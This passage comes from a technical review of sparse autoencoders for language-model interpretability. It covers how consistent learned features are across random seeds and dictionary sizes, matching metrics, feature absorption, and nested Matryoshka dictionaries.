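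Bhalla and colleagues generalise this by treating an activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds, each inside a low-dimensional subspace. An SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of latents, no larger than the subspace's dimension, reconstructs all of it. Otherwise the SAE may tile the manifold, with each latent active on only one region. These regions may be nearly separate, as when each day has its own latent, or they may overlap, with many redundant latents, which the paper calls dilution.

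They prove that capture is possible if a group of $k$ directions spans the manifold's $k$-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and the dictionary's coherence is below $1/(2k-1)$, which is ⅓ for a plane. The theorem applies to an ideal search for the codes, not to a trained encoder. Ordinary SAE latents also can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three of them to capture a circle centred on the origin, unless its bias shifts the circle.

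Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found that none captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold needs. For the days of the week, individual latents responded to particular days, and the shape of the region in which each latent was strongest depended on the type of SAE. For years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that learned dictionaries differ between runs partly because the same manifold can be tiled in different ways. They partly reassembled the manifolds by looking for latents that tend to fire together or to exclude one another, but comparing the latents' directions worked poorly.

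Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes are compatible with a fixed set of features. If the amounts of a few features are correlated in the right way, the sum of those features traces out a curve. Small groups of latents in the researchers' SAEs did reproduce the shapes for dates and colours. This answers the claim that a curve cannot be a sum of directions, but it doesn't show that the directions are unique. The researchers' uniqueness theorem requires features to occur in every combination, and features that together trace out a circle don't meet that requirement.

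## How much do learned features change with the random seed?

The uniqueness theorems rest on conditions that language models probably don't meet, so they leave open whether two runs of SAE training will agree. Researchers test this by training the same SAE several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed, and comparing the dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines canonical units as a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. If the dictionaries differ between seeds, their latents cannot all be canonical units.

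### Comparing two dictionaries

The usual measure of how alike two directions are is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Because the order of latents is arbitrary, latent 12 in one run has no special connection with latent 12 in another. One therefore has to pair the latents up before comparing them.

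Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar latent in the second, so several latents can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each latent only once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity in polynomial time.

The two rules can give different results. Suppose one dictionary has directions at 0°, 20° and 90° in a plane, and the other has directions at 10°, 80° and 270°. Every direction in the first dictionary is 10° from its nearest neighbour in the second, a similarity of 0.98, so nearest-neighbour matching finds a partner for all three. But the directions at 0° and 20° have the same nearest neighbour, the one at 10°. The best one-to-one pairing matches 20° with 10° and 90° with 80°, which leaves 0° paired with the perpendicular direction at 270°, so only two of the three match.

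In large dictionaries, the choice of matching rule seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used one-to-one matching and found almost the same share of matches when they used nearest neighbours instead. Gerasimov and colleagues, who used nearest neighbours, found that the two rules picked out nearly identical sets of latents.

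Both papers count two latents as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7. Gerasimov's group took this threshold from Leask and colleagues, who chose it for GPT-2 after exploratory analysis and used 0.4 for another model. A similarity of 0.7 would almost never arise by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one nearest to a given direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.15. But latents that match at 0.7 can still be far from identical. They can be 46° apart, with about half the squared length of one perpendicular to the other.

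### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for every SAE and varied only the initial weights. They then matched latents between SAEs twice, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

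By this standard, two runs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The similarities on Pythia fell into two groups. Pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average similarity of 0.72, and the others averaged 0.33. The two latents in a low-similarity pair usually responded to unrelated kinds of text.

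Training more SAEs did not produce matches for most of the unmatched latents. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, independently of the other runs, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would remain unmatched. So latents must differ greatly in how reproducible they are. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of unmatched latents fell slowly as they added runs, and that a curve levelling off above zero fitted better than one falling to zero, though nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

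Some unmatched latents are meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe what activates each latent, then tested whether the description let the model distinguish text that activates the latent from text that doesn't. Latents found in more runs had better descriptions on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Using its description, the model answered correctly about 87% of the time, yet the latent's partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. They picked this example for its high score, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a single run can miss a pattern that a person would recognise.

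### What makes two runs agree more

Paulo and Belrose varied the settings one at a time on Pythia. Two runs shared fewer latents when the dictionary was larger or more latents could be active at once, and they shared more when training lasted longer. On GPT-2, SAEs that used ReLU and a penalty on activity agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs did. So did gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

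Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that latents are less stable across seeds when more of them can be active at once. They measured each latent's reappearance rate, the share of other runs in which it has a match, and called a latent stable if the rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. When they raised the limit on active latents from 32 to 80 on GPT-2, the unstable share rose from 5% to 12% and the stable share fell from 62% to 50%. This fits the theory in the previous section that a stricter sparsity limit rules out more rival dictionaries.

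The unstable share fell early in training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, while the stable share kept growing slowly.

The effect of dictionary size is less consistent than the Pythia results suggest. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% in the fourth layer of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in the seventh layer of Pythia-160M. Both models have 768 dimensions, so the ratio of latents to dimensions cannot explain the difference.

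### Why earlier work found more agreement

According to Paulo and Belrose, two earlier studies found that more than 90% of latents were shared between GPT-2 runs. They attribute the difference from their own result to the earlier studies' smaller dictionaries and use of ReLU instead of TopK.

Dictionary size probably does not explain the result in one of these studies, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). About 26,000 of its dictionary's 46,080 latents were still in use after training, so the dictionary was not much smaller than the Pythia dictionary of 32,768. The activation function is a more likely explanation. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of latents were stable with ReLU and a penalty, compared with 52% for TopK at a similar level of sparsity. The matching rule may also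 have contributed, because Braun and colleagues matched latents by nearest neighbour, using only their decoder directions.

In the same study, agreement between runs depended on what the SAE had to reproduce. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs end to end, by inserting the rebuilt activations into GPT-2 and penalising changes in its output, without requiring the activations themselves to match. Runs trained this way learned quite different latents, but runs agreed again when the SAE also had to match the activations in later layers. The circuits that Edge Pruning found likewise varied more when they only had to choose the right name.

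SAEs can also learn similar features because they started from the same seed. The researchers behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same random seed. Another group had used the collection to match latents between adjacent layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of that matching probably depended on the shared seed.

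### Ninety-six runs

To estimate how reproducible each latent is, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. They took one SAE as a reference and, for each of its latents, counted how many of the other 95 had a matching decoder direction. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

Many latents returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group returned in almost none. In the tables for this setting, 45% or 52% of latents are stable and 8% or 10% are unstable, so between 38% and 47% are neither. Gerasimov and colleagues, however, describe relatively few latents as lying in the middle. Since the overall average is 75%, these intermediate latents must return in roughly two thirds of runs on average, so the stable and unstable groups are better seen as the two ends of a range.

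An average reappearance rate of 75% is the same kind of number as the 42% and 30% above, because averaging the rate over all latents gives the average share of the reference dictionary that has a match in another run. But the measurements differ in nearly every other way.

| | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Paulo and Belrose | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
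| Activations | MLP output | MLP output | Residual stream |
| Latents | About 131,000 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Weights that must match | Encoder and decoder | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Average share matched in another run | 30% | 42% | About 75% |

Requiring the encoder to match as well can only lower the share of matching features. The model, the part of the model studied and the dictionary size also differ, and nobody has measured how much each contributes to the gap. So the 75% result doesn't refute the 30% result, and the gap doesn't show that GPT-2 has better-defined features than Llama.

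### Which latents fail to return?

Unstable latents were active less often than stable ones in the GPT-2 experiment, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. On Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents had no match in any other run and the most common had matches in all of them, but a considerable number of unmatched latents were also fairly common.

Automatic descriptions of the two groups differ too. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4% and 32%. A typical unstable latent responds to words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. After Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 100 labelled examples, it sorted 88 of 100 new latents into the right group from the descriptions alone.

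To see how much the latents matter, the researchers set some of them to zero and measured how well the SAE still rebuilt the activations. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than makes up for stable latents being active about 2.4 times as often. Removing the unstable latents still barely affected the reconstruction, while removing the stable ones damaged it badly. GPT-2's next-token predictions showed the same pattern when the researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model.

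Reconstruction error may explain part of this link. Getting a minor direction right reduces an SAE's error only slightly, so training does little to make different runs agree on that direction. Low importance would then cause instability, and the masking test would confirm it without showing whether the model has a definite feature there.

### Different latents in the same subspace

When a latent does not reappear in a new run, that run may have missed the latent's part of the activation space or divided it differently. The rotated pairs of opposite directions in the previous section are an example of the second case, since two runs could learn the same plane but none of the same directions.

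Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this using the effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of directions really spreads over. One puts the decoder directions side by side in a matrix and computes its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which measure the spread along successive perpendicular axes. Then

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

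If the spread is equal along $r$ axes and zero along the rest, the effective rank is $r$. In sets of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% to 81% for stable latents.

The unstable latents of different runs also lie in much the same region. The axes along which they vary most in one run account for nearly as much of the variation in another run as that run's own axes do. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

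This is good evidence that the instability has structure, but the subspace is not small. An effective rank of 59% to 65% means 450 to 500 dimensions, and any 500-dimensional subspace contains about 65% of the squared length of a random direction in this space. Two runs can share a subspace this large and still differ a great deal within it.

A synthetic test shows that the proposed mechanism can work. The researchers built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, with eight active at a time. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The planar 20 had a reappearance rate of about 25%, although the runs agreed on the plane better than chance. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so these data violate the spark condition that the uniqueness theorems require.

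But a further step in the same experiment complicates the conclusion that the 20 features are not identifiable. Where an SAE used exactly one unstable latent, the researchers subtracted the stable latents' contributions from the activation vector. The remainders formed clusters around the true features, and replacing the unstable directions with the cluster centres brought them much closer to those features. The data therefore contained information about individual features that the SAEs had not recovered. The clusters are easy to find here because every active feature has an amount of exactly 1 and the number of features is known, neither of which holds for a language model. Gerasimov and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnostic and don't claim that every unstable latent in GPT-2 comes from a shared subspace.

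### The case that consistency is attainable

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that agreement between runs depends on choices researchers can control, and that they should report it alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their measure, PW-MCC, is the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching $\pi$ between two dictionaries of $F$ directions:

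$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{F}\, \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \big|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\big|.$$

The score is an average with no threshold, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the runs share 80% of their latents. If every pair had a similarity of 0.69, the score would be 0.69 and no latent would pass the threshold of 0.7. If half the pairs were identical and the other half had a similarity of 0.38, the score would be the same, but half the latents would pass.

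Their theoretical argument uses the theorem of Hillar and Sommer from the previous section, which requires that no two codes with at most $k$ active features give the same vector. Song and colleagues derive this condition from the requirement that the trained SAE's encoder recover any code with at most $k$ active latents from the vector built from that code. Two different codes then cannot give the same vector, because the encoder returns only one code for each vector.

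For $k \ge 2$, the theorem of O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt rules this property out for any SAE that has more latents than dimensions and an encoder with a single matrix product. Song and colleagues expect the property to hold only approximately in practice, but they don't prove how closely two dictionaries must agree in that case. They acknowledge that high scores on language models are empirical evidence of consistency, not a guarantee.

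### Results on synthetic data and on language models

On synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time, TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, and SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty reached 0.63. The 0.63 is very weak evidence of recovery, because by a rough calculation two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6. Directions have little room to differ in so small a space. In 768 dimensions, with 16,384 latents, the chance level is only about 0.15.

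During training, agreement between runs rose and fell with similarity to the true features, so Song and colleagues propose using agreement as a substitute when the true features are unknown. The substitute worked less well when the number of latents didn't match the number of features. With 160 latents for 80 features, similarity to the true features was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. Several latents were good approximations to the same feature, and different runs contained different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features, both were low, with similarity at 0.75 and agreement at 0.60.

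When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs gave the common ones a disproportionate share of their latents. The same bias appeared in Pythia-160M. Matched latents active on about one token per million had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most active. An average over the whole dictionary can therefore hide poor agreement on rare features.

For the main experiments, the researchers trained seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each type. TopK had the highest agreement on both models, scoring 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. Gerasimov and colleagues found the reverse ranking on GPT-2. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

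| Type of SAE | Stable on GPT-2 | Unstable on GPT-2 | Explained variance on GPT-2 | PW-MCC on Pythia-160M | PW-MCC on Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 81% | 0.3% | 0.833 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 62% | 3.4% | 0.884 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| BatchTopK (the limit applies to a batch on average) | 52% | 9.7% | 0.892 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| TopK | 52% | 9.8% | 0.892 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

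The most likely reason for the reversal is that some latents are rarely or never active. A latent that never activates learns almost nothing, so it stays near its random starting direction and is unlikely to match any latent in another run. Song and colleagues report many such latents in their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia, and each one lowers the average as much as a badly matched common latent would. Gerasimov's group added a term to the training loss that brings inactive latents back into use. Only 0.3% of the latents in their ReLU SAEs were unstable, so very few were probably inactive. Comparing only active latents, or weighting latents by how often they are active, would show whether TopK still ranks first.

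The high scores also depend partly on the choice of settings. For TopK on Pythia, agreement was highest with 20 active latents, the smallest number tested, which fits the other groups' finding that fewer active latents mean more agreement. But 20 may not be enough to represent the activations well. Song and colleagues saw no strong trade-off between agreement and reconstruction in their experiments, whereas on GPT-2 the most stable type of SAE had the worst reconstruction in the table.

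The disagreement with Paulo and Belrose is smaller than the headline figures suggest, but measurement doesn't explain all of it. In one comparison of two TopK runs on Pythia, 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, which is much more agreement than 42%, even allowing for the lower cutoff. The dictionaries in that comparison were half the size, were trained on the residual stream instead of an MLP block, and had to match only in the decoder. So high agreement is possible in at least some settings, but the Llama result shows that a standard recipe doesn't ensure it.

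### Methods for raising stability

One approach is to constrain the SAE. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) did this with archetypal SAEs, which tie each direction to typical points, or archetypes, derived from the training data, so that different runs share the same archetypes. The method comes from work on vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from it on text activations. Song and colleagues also warn that such geometric constraints may limit what the dictionary can represent.

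In an ordinary SAE, the order of the latents is arbitrary, but another constraint fixes it. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) required the first few latents to reconstruct the activations as well as they can, and required the same of successively larger groups that include them. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, this improved consistency. They themselves tested a related idea, requiring a single SAE to work at several levels of sparsity. On GPT-2, this reduced the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8% but lowered explained variance from 0.892 to 0.876.

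Changing the loss can also help. Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, so Gerasimov's group gave more weight to errors along directions in which the activations vary little. This reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse.

Researchers can also train several SAEs and combine them. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) proposed ensembles of SAEs trained either independently or in sequence. Simply joining the dictionaries produces one that is several times larger and full of near-duplicates. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this by pooling the latents from all the runs and dropping any whose similarity to one already kept was 0.7 or more. They made a new SAE from the 16,384 remaining latents with the highest reappearance rates and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

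The pooled SAE had far fewer unstable latents and nearly the original explained variance. An SAE built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training. On standard tests, the pooled SAE was slightly better than an ordinary one at predicting concepts from a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly worse at changing one concept without affecting others (0.090 against 0.107). Building it requires training all the source SAEs, although a modest number was enough. During the brief final training, some selected latents drifted towards directions with lower reappearance rates, which suggests those directions are useful for reconstruction.

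### Is a stable latent a true one?

Agreement between runs shows that the training procedure leads to the same answer from different starting points, but that answer can still be wrong. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most, normally gives the same directions every time because it has no random seed, yet few researchers take those directions to be a model's features. Similarly, if two features always occur together, like the trees and pavements of the previous section, every SAE can learn the same single direction for the pair instead of one for each feature.

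The runs in these experiments use the same data, loss and architecture, so they share any bias these introduce. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they varied only the randomness of training, and that consistent features can still give a plausible but false account of the model. A harder test would change the text as well as the seed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg changed the text in their comparison, and many directions had no match.

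Some evidence suggests that stability reflects more than the procedure. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, and nearly all the stable latents disappeared across a wide range of thresholds. Automatic descriptions of the remaining latents could still get high scores, so a convincing description is weaker evidence than a match in other runs. In the masking test, stable latents also mattered more for GPT-2's predictions. Both results make it more likely that stable latents reflect structure in the trained model, but that structure could be a mixture of features or one part of a curve.

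An unstable latent can still represent a real feature. In the synthetic test with 160 latents for 80 features, each run found nearly all the features, even though the runs agreed only moderately. In a language model, rare features are the most likely to appear in one run but not another, and Song and colleagues point out that these may include features for minority groups and less common languages. Keeping only the latents that recur across runs would make a dictionary more reproducible, but it could also remove those features.

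## Do learned features stay the same as the dictionary grows?

Retraining with a new random seed tests whether a dictionary is unique, but canonical units must also be complete and atomic (indivisible). To test the last two properties, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes. If a dictionary of some size found all the canonical units, a larger one should add no new information.

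The experiments used eight SAEs, each with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2. The number of latents doubles from each SAE to the next.

| Latents | Active per token | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
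| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The first doubling of the dictionary lowered the error by 18%, and the last lowered it by less than 6%. The error was still falling at the largest size, but that decline doesn't show whether the extra latents represent new features or describe the old ones in finer detail.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

To find out, Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching:

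1. Add one latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one, with its encoder weights and decoder direction, and measure the error again. If the error falls, the latent supplies something that was missing. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice.
2. Sort the larger SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the smaller one. On GPT-2, those below 0.7 count as "novel" and the rest as "reconstruction" latents. This is a shortcut, because there are too many combinations of latents to test.
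3. Add all the novel latents.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE that resembles it, and swap each linked group as a whole.

One novel latent in the 1,536-latent SAE responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smallest SAE has a similarity of only 0.35 and responds to words such as "suggest" and "note". When the "make sure" latent is active, the smallest SAE's error is 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the SAE that contains the latent.

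In a post on the same experiments, Bussmann and Leask give the counts for these two SAEs. Of the 657 latents below the threshold, 628 lowered the error. Of the 879 above it, 598 raised the error and 281 lowered it. The share of new latents is therefore 43% by similarity and 59% by effect on the error. Bussmann and Leask give about 35% in the post's introduction, which matches neither figure.

Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the error by almost 10%, about half the gain from using the larger SAE. It also raised the number of active latents from 35 to about 53. The swaps then brought that number down to the larger SAE's 39.5. Most swaps raised the error on their own, but the whole sequence lowered it.

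The smallest dictionary is incomplete, which is unsurprising because it has no more latents than GPT-2 has dimensions. A better test is whether new latents keep appearing in larger dictionaries. Bussmann and Leask built a combined dictionary by going through the SAEs in order of size and adding each latent whose similarity to everything already collected was below 0.7. The collection had 10,485 latents after the SAE with 12,288, and about 40,000 after the next two SAEs, which have 73,728 latents between them. So about 40% of the latents in those two SAEs had no match among the latents already collected.

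Some of these latents may be novel only because the SAEs were trained with different seeds. Leask and colleagues found that two SAEs with 3,072 latents each and different seeds matched on 94% of their latents, so about 6% would count as novel even with no change in size. Agreement between seeds may be lower in larger dictionaries, but it would have to be far lower to explain why 40% of latents are novel.

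### Taking a latent apart

A larger dictionary can also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one, so a sparsity penalty favours it even though colour and shape are independent.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 "meta-latents", about four of which were active for each direction, and it explained 55% of the variance. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of an unrelated direction in 768 dimensions, so the decoder directions clearly share structure.

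Their main example is a latent for Albert Einstein. Its direction is approximately a sum of six meta-latents:

| Meta-latent | Amount |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Famous people | 0.30 |
| Space and astronomy | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

GPT-4o-mini, given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, picked the latent's description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with their nearest equivalents from ordinary SAEs, and retraining its encoder, made its reconstruction only slightly worse.

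It is less clear that this means "Einstein" is not an atomic feature. The model may represent "scientist" and "German" separately, in which case the SAE has bundled features that always accompany Einstein. Or the model might have a single Einstein feature whose direction is close to those of other scientists and Germans, perhaps because later layers treat them alike. The meta-SAE is trained only on decoder directions, which would share components in both cases, so its decomposition can't distinguish between them.

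For example, suppose a model has one feature for each of twenty scientists, with directions

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(s + u_i),$$

where $s$ is common to all twenty and the $u_i$ are perpendicular to $s$ and to one another. A meta-SAE with room for only a few directions would learn $s$ and explain half of every scientist's direction, whether or not the model ever uses $s$ alone. The real meta-SAE has 21 times fewer meta-latents than there are directions to explain, so it too has to look for what they have in common. If the six meta-latents for Einstein were perpendicular and of length 1, they would account for only about 37% of the squared length of his direction. The remainder may include whatever distinguishes him from other famous German scientists.

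The decomposition shows that a latent's direction is not necessarily a basic unit of description, but only intervening on the parts can show that the model uses them. In an informal test on GPT-2, steering with meta-latents could make the model associate Tokyo with French and the euro while still placing it in Japan. This suggests that at least some of the parts have separate effects, though the test covered only a few cities.

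### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, because both latents are easy to identify and either level of detail may be useful.

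They also found that another SAE for the same model has a latent that seems to detect words starting with "S" but stays inactive on "short", which the model can spell. A latent for "short" is active instead. Its direction has a similarity of 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction that a linear classifier finds in the raw activations. That is about a fifth of the "S" latent's similarity, but the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it contributes about as much to the "starts with S" direction.

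Here the researchers could test whether the model uses the shared component. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the narrow latent has absorbed part of the broad feature, and the broad latent fails to activate on some inputs where that feature is present.

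Sparsity rewards absorption whenever one feature implies another. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. A share $q$ of inputs contains $f_1$ alone, a share $p$ contains $f_1 + f_2$, and $f_2$ never occurs alone. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with two latents, in which $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

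$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot h\big), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_2 \cdot h),$$

$$\hat h = z_1 f_1 + z_2 (f_2 + \delta f_1).$$

If $h = f_1$, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, and the reconstruction is exact. If $h = f_1 + f_2$, then $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, and

$$\hat h = (1-\delta) f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2.$$

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every $\delta$, but the average penalty is

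$$\alpha\,\big[\,q + p\,(2 - \delta)\,\big],$$

which is lowest at $\delta = 1$. The first latent then responds to words starting with "S" except "short".

This calculation lets the second decoder direction grow longer as $\delta$ increases. If it keeps the usual length of 1, the amounts for $f_1 + f_2$ sum to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. The reduction is smaller, but full absorption still gives the smallest sum. A limit on the number of active latents also favors full absorption, which represents "short" with one latent instead of two.

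In a test with four known features, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When a narrow feature occurred only together with a broad one, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. Some absorption remained when the narrow feature occurred without the broad one 5% of the time. If the broad feature varied in strength, its latent could stay weakly active alongside the narrow feature's latent, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption.

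They then measured absorption of first-letter features in hundreds of SAEs for language models. They counted the words whose first letter the linear classifier identified correctly, but for which the letter's main latents were all inactive and a single other latent accounted for most of the effect. They found such words in every SAE they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the measure to both.

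Absorption also complicates the comparison of dictionaries. In the two-feature example, the first latent's decoder direction is $f_1$ whatever the value of $\delta$. Matching by decoder direction would therefore count it as the same latent in a small and a large SAE, even if it had stopped responding to "short". Stitching can also miss new information. The absorbing latent has a similarity of 0.71 to $f_1$, just above the threshold for a reconstruction latent, although it carries the new feature $f_2$. Adding it to a small SAE that has only $f_1$ does not change the error, because it supplies the missing $f_2$ but counts $f_1$ twice.

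### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

One remedy is to stop broad latents from relying on narrow ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries at once. If $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert h - \hat h_m \rVert_2^2,$$

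where $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of increasing sizes that ends with the whole dictionary.

Suppose the smallest dictionary includes the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. On the word "short", its reconstruction lacks $f_2$, which adds 1 to the error, and absorption adds another $\delta^2$ because part of $f_1$ is missing too. If the loss also includes an activity penalty, counted once, absorption lowers that penalty by $\alpha\delta$ on the same input. The total loss is lowest at $\delta = \alpha/2$, so with a small penalty, nesting should remove most of the absorption but leave a little.

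Nesting greatly reduced absorption in Gemma-2-2B. Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs with and without nesting, at about 40 active latents per token. The absorption rate was 0.05 with nesting and 0.49 without. On average, the nested SAE needed one latent per first letter, while the SAE without nesting needed three. The nested SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

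They also tracked absorption across dictionaries of several sizes for a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" appeared, and the general latent stopped responding to those names. A nested SAE with 25,000 latents had latents for both names and a general latent that still responded to them.

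The protection only works if a smaller dictionary contains the broad latent but not the narrow one. The nested dictionaries for Gemma had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, so more than half of the latents are only in the largest one. If both latents of a pair are among those, the loss doesn't protect the broad one from the narrow one. Drawing the sizes at random during training would avoid fixed boundaries, but fixed sizes scored slightly better on Gemma. First letters are also an easy case for nesting because they are such broad features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test to families of related concepts, which helps check results that rest on spelling.

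Another approach is the matching pursuit SAE, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic hierarchies. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), the matching pursuit SAE recovered a hierarchy with correlations within and between levels, while the other two could not fully reconstruct the data. Chanin's later experience with matching pursuit on language models, described earlier, was less encouraging.

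*Tree SAE* also objects that none of these methods identifies which latents are parents and which are children. Researchers have to infer the pairs afterwards, for instance from cosine similarity, and some of these pairs are not hierarchical. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

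### Is there a size at which the dictionary stops changing?

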